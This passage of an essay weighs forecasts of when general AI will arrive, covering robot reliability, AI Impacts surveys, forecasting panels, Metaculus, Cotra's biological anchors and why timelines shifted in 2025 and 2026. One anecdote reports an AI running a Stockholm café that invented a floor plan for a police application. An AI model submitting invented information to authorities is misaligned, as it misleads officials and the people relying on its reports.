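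The remaining problem is reliability over a whole job, because errors accumulate, as LeCun argued they do in language models. Suppose that clearing up after dinner takes 50 actions and the robot succeeds at each 96% of the time, the rate on the Mercedes-Benz lines. If it couldn't correct its mistakes, it would finish without an error on only 13% of evenings (0.96⁵⁰). To do so on 90% of evenings, it would have to succeed at each action 99.8% of the time.

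Robots can often try again, so not every attempt has to succeed. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up in a few seconds. But it can't undo breaking a dish or injuring a patient in a fall during a lift, so robots need to be far more reliable for nursing or electrical work than for sorting laundry. Language models can recover from errors in software, but to do the same in a kitchen, they would have to detect that a plate is slipping in time to catch it.

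## How much weight can the forecasts bear?

People have been forecasting general-purpose machines since the 1950s, and the early forecasts were much too optimistic. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had 250 words and six grammar rules, and the researchers had picked sentences that suited it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machines might be translating useful material within three to five years. The US government funded research for about a decade, but in 1966 its advisory committee, ALPAC, reported no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and most of the funding stopped.

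Forecasts of general intelligence did no better. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in *Computation* (1967) that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

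Simon and Minsky had seen computers prove theorems and play draughts, but they had no measure of how much was left to do. Today's forecasters can extrapolate from years of test scores, which is an improvement. They still have to guess how far doing well on a test is from doing a whole job, and Dostert got much the same guess wrong.

### Dates for individual tasks

More recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when AI will be able to do specific tasks, and enough time has passed to check some of the answers. The 2016 dates below come from the first survey, which Grace and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Each date is the year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task.

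| Task | Survey | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate between popular languages as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Done by about 2023 |
| Translate an unknown language from one bilingual text, as well as experts | 2016 | 2033 | Not done |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Done by about 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2016 | 2024 | Done by 2023 or 2024 |
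| Write simple programs in Python | 2022 | 2027 | Done by 2023 or 2024 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2016 | 2022 | Not done |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | Done in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof |

The researchers were nearly right about ordinary translation, although the question covered only popular languages. The second translation task is closer to what a universal system would need for languages with few speakers. Experiments with Kalamang, in which models were given a whole grammar book, suggest that models are still some way from being able to do it.

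The researchers' programming forecasts got worse as the date approached. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 2022 they had moved the Python task back to 2027, and a year later they brought it forward to 2025. *Shrinking AGI timelines* says AI could perhaps already do the task in 2023. The mathematics forecast was wrong by almost three decades. Todd, who compared many forecasts with results, also misjudged the mathematics, giving AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

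If AI does a task earlier than the median forecast, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since about half of all tasks should come early if the forecasters are well calibrated. But the large errors here follow a pattern, with AI early at writing and mathematics and late at laundry. They don't show that researchers are always too cautious, and moving all their dates earlier would be a mistake, because the strong version of a universal system includes a great deal of physical work like laundry.

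### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts also asks about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks separately about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. AI Impacts increased the number of participants from about 700 in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises them.

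| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In these surveys, the forecast wait for AI that can do all tasks fell from 45 years to 18 in only eight years, contrary to the common joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away.

The gap between the two columns is a bigger problem. In 2024 it was 56 years, even though an occupation is only a set of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the later date to the time employers need to put AI to use. That can't be the intended difference, because the instructions for both questions were to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption. Some respondents may have overlooked those instructions.

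The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents consider several specific ones, including surgeon and AI researcher. Someone who has just thought about surgery may see more obstacles than someone who imagines "every task" in the abstract. If so, the later dates reflect more careful thought, but not necessarily better knowledge of what AI can do.

Other answers are hard to reconcile too. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers in 2023 gave a 25% chance of AI doing every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though an AI that could do every task could do that job.

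### Years or probabilities

The wording also changes the dates. Half of the respondents estimate the years in which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half estimate how likely it is within 10, 20 and 50 years. The second group gives later dates, although someone with a settled opinion would describe the same curve either way. The reason may be that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it eventually will.

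To combine the answers, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how much the results depend on such choices. Adamczewski pooled the 2023 survey's answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The survey's usual headline figure, a 50% chance by 2047, uses only one of these two sets of answers.

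The sample has weaknesses as well. AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses. About 10% of people answered, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds names. The answers were also 21 months old when they appeared, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

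Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a newer, much smaller survey, in which the website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who expect AGI soon must expect the breakthrough soon too. The sample is too small to put much weight on these numbers.

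### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The best recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered questions between 20 April and 11 May. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding. A system on general sale must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

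The median expert gave 2050 as the date, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall probabilities are therefore lower:

P(by 2050) ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

By the same method, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% around 2057 rather than 2050. These figures are approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 and the same 80% chance of AGI before 2100.

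The experts were predicting when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could happen years after a system meets the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to an earlier question of this kind. It had asked what share of panelists would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", and it reported the experts' average answer, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if everyone expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", they may think there is almost no chance that a majority will. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected its report after critics explained the mistake.

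The panel also seems to underestimate near-term progress. Both experts and superforecasters predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would take people about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. If the panel underestimates progress over eight months, it may also do so over 25 years, although this evidence covers only software.

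### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a community prediction. Its main question on the subject is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In 2020 the median answer was about 50 years away. By early 2025 it was April 2030, and by late October that year it had moved back to June 2033. In February 2026 it was still 2033. The latest available forecast, from between mid-May and October 2026, has a median of 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

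Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies a question from another forecasting site, requires a single system to pass four tests. One is a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can send it text, images and audio. The system must also assemble a detailed model car from instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, and solve programming problems like those companies set in job interviews.

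Leading models of late 2026 can easily meet the last two requirements. The model car is probably the hardest, since it needs a robot with good control of its fingers. 80,000 Hours considers this requirement too strict for anyone interested in office work or science, but also finds the question too lenient, because a system could pass without being able to carry out a long project. Passing would also prove little about universality, since assembling one model car is a small part of physical work.

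Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. Its AGI forecast is dated January 2023 (Samotsvety, 2023), though some websites date the same figures to January 2026. Eight members estimated when a system would pass a difficult Turing test against an unusually knowledgeable person who can consult experts. Their estimates averaged 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median of 2041. They made these estimates before GPT-4 and would probably give earlier dates now.

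Samotsvety's excellent record may also mean less here. The group says that its record comes mostly from questions about politics and technology that were resolved within 12 months, and nobody has a long record on 30-year questions about AI.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast transformative AI (TAI) by calculation rather than intuition. She defined TAI as AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system and when someone would be able to afford it.

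Cotra used the brain as a guide to the amount. Suppose it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the figure Erdil also used. A person who is 32 years old has been alive for about 10⁹ seconds, which gives one possible answer:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ calculations

This "lifetime anchor" assumes that a machine could learn as efficiently as a person. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all animal brains had done about 10⁴¹ calculations over evolution. She gave most of the weight to estimates between the two, which start from a neural network about as powerful as a brain and use the learning efficiency of existing networks to work out how much training it would need.

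She then projected falling computing prices, growing training budgets, and methods that need less computing for the same result. Combining these trends gave a median of about 2050.

In 2022, Cotra moved this estimate to about 2040, partly because she had come to think AI could become transformative by automating AI research, which might not require mastery of long, varied tasks. In the 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and Erdil, her median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 13 years away, or about 2036.

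Her assumption that better methods would halve the required computing every two to three years also turned out to be far too cautious. Epoch AI's researchers later estimated that the computing required for language models had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years makes training 16 times as efficient, while halving every eight months makes it about 33,000 times as efficient.

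Cotra's method has the advantage that people can see which assumption was wrong and replace it. A serious weakness is that the date depends heavily on how much weight each estimate gets. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and knowledge of the brain is little help in choosing the weights. Training runs had already passed the lifetime anchor by 2022 without producing transformative AI.

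### Why the dates moved in 2025 and 2026

Between 2023 and early 2025, most forecasts moved earlier. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, accelerated this trend at the end of 2024. In the second half of 2025, forecasts moved later, and people came to expect a longer wait than they had before those models, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026). Early in 2026, forecasts moved earlier again.

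In July, 80,000 Hours published an explanation by Rob Wiblin, its podcast host. The reasoning models had generalised less than people hoped, and the agents of 2025 were too unreliable for most work. GPT-5 was about as good as expected from earlier trends, but the public considered it a flop. Wiblin had also believed that models were improving largely because companies let them use more and more computing for each answer, which would eventually make AI more expensive than people.

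Then Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and in December tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave it to do substantial projects alone. AI companies' revenue grew even faster than optimists had expected. Redwood Research also found that as models took on longer tasks, their costs stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge, which weakened Wiblin's worry about cost.

Some evidence pointed the other way. Andon Labs put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and it invented a floor plan for an application to the police. After two months, the café had $2,000 left of its original $18,000. On a new test that simulates a month of office work, the best model completed everything required in only about 3% of cases. Overall, Wiblin shortened his own forecast by about one year.

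The measured rate of progress changed much less than opinion did. Wiblin points to an Epoch AI index that combines about 40 tests. The index began rising two to three times as fast in September 2024 and continued at that pace while many people grew more pessimistic. Some of the 2025 swing in opinion was therefore probably a reaction to disappointing products.

The swings in Metaculus's forecasts hardly mattered for the outlook to 2050. The date by which its forecasters saw a 75% chance of arrival moved from April 2038 to June 2045 and then to October 2036, so they always put the chance of arrival by 2050 above 75%.

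### Probabilities by 2035, 2050 and 2070

Few forecasters give a probability for each of these years. Where they don't, the table gives the range that their other answers imply, or a rough estimate linearly interpolated between two of them. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives probabilities of 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

| Forecast | Definition | Physical work | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2070 |
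|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Included | Under 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Included | Under 10% | 10–20% | Under 20% |
| Adamczewski, 2023 data | The two definitions above, pooled | Included | Under 20% | Just over 20% | About 45% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90% of professionals | Left out | Under 20% | About 40% | 60–80% |
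| Metaculus, 2026 | One system passes four tests | One model car | 50–75% | Over 75% | Over 75% |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | AI passes a difficult Turing test | Left out | About 40% | 63% | About 70% |
| Cotra, 2022 | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution | No set tasks | About 33% | About 60% | Over 60% |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Left out | Just over 50% | Over 75% | Over 75% |

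The forecasts depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. AI researchers gave a 10–20% chance by 2050 when asked about occupations, but over 50% when asked about tasks. These two definitions are the closest to the strong version of a universal system, because they include all physical work. Averaging the two contradictory answers gives a figure in between but doesn't show which is right. None of the definitions requires a system to handle thousands of languages, so even a perfect forecast of one of these milestones would leave the multilingual part of the question open.

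Forecasters who use similar definitions can disagree a lot about the median date and still agree about whether the system will arrive within several decades. For example, if two people each have a bell curve of possible dates with a standard deviation of 15 years, one centred on 2035 and the other on 2045, their medians differ by ten years, but both put most of the probability within the next several decades.

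| Median date | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| 2045 | 25% | 63% | 95% |

The first person thinks AGI is twice as likely to arrive by 2035 as the second does, but their probabilities for arrival by 2070 differ by only four percentage points. Real forecasters usually give more probability to very late dates, or to AGI never arriving, so their long-range estimates agree less closely. In Samotsvety, one member's median was 2034 and another's was 2050. They gave AGI a 75% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050, and a 78% and 70% chance by 2100. Kokotajlo and Erdil both have medians well before 2050, though they can seem to disagree completely about the next three years.

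### Selection, incentives and shared assumptions

This agreement is less convincing because the forecasters are not a random sample of well-informed people. People who think AI is unimportant seldom forecast it on Metaculus, and Samotsvety warns that its members who took part may have been the ones more interested in AI. According to 80,000 Hours, the median estimate in a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters who were not selected for an interest in AI was only a 25% chance of general AI by 2048, on Metaculus's definition. However, those superforecasters knew less about AI, and events have already disproved some of their predictions about computing power.

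Company leaders' forecasts have been fairly accurate, even though leaders have an interest in promising early dates. Todd found that reading a leader's "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have worked well over the past year and a half. That record covers specific near-term abilities, which leaders can see in unreleased models. It is much weaker evidence of how well they can predict when robots will be able to do nursing. Members of the public who forecast for fun get little reward for being right on a question that may stay open until 2200.

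Forecasters also rely on the same evidence and read one another's work. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts by individuals and groups. Of those it tracked over 2025, only Todd's moved earlier. Every forecaster who made an update between January and April 2026 then moved earlier. When errors are shared, a larger number of forecasts adds little. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts are worth only this many independent ones:

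n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 15 forecasts are equivalent to 15 / 8, or fewer than two, independent forecasts. The true correlation is unknown, but 0.5 doesn't seem high for people who study the same METR graph.

FutureSearch adds that a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision. Anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year has a reason to move it now. By that standard, the long series of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that forecasters adjusted too slowly. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) likewise reports the latest AI100 panel's view that few people had predicted where AI would be today.

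But not every recent error was in that direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a test on which models scored lower than forecasters expected, although the shortfall may have been chance. The record also can't yet test the most important assumption the forecasts share. Most of the early dates depend on computing power continuing to grow quickly or on AI research making up for a slowdown, and Alexander expects a shortage of computing around 2028. If the shortage came and AI couldn't compensate for it, many of these forecasts would be too early, even if people had made them independently.
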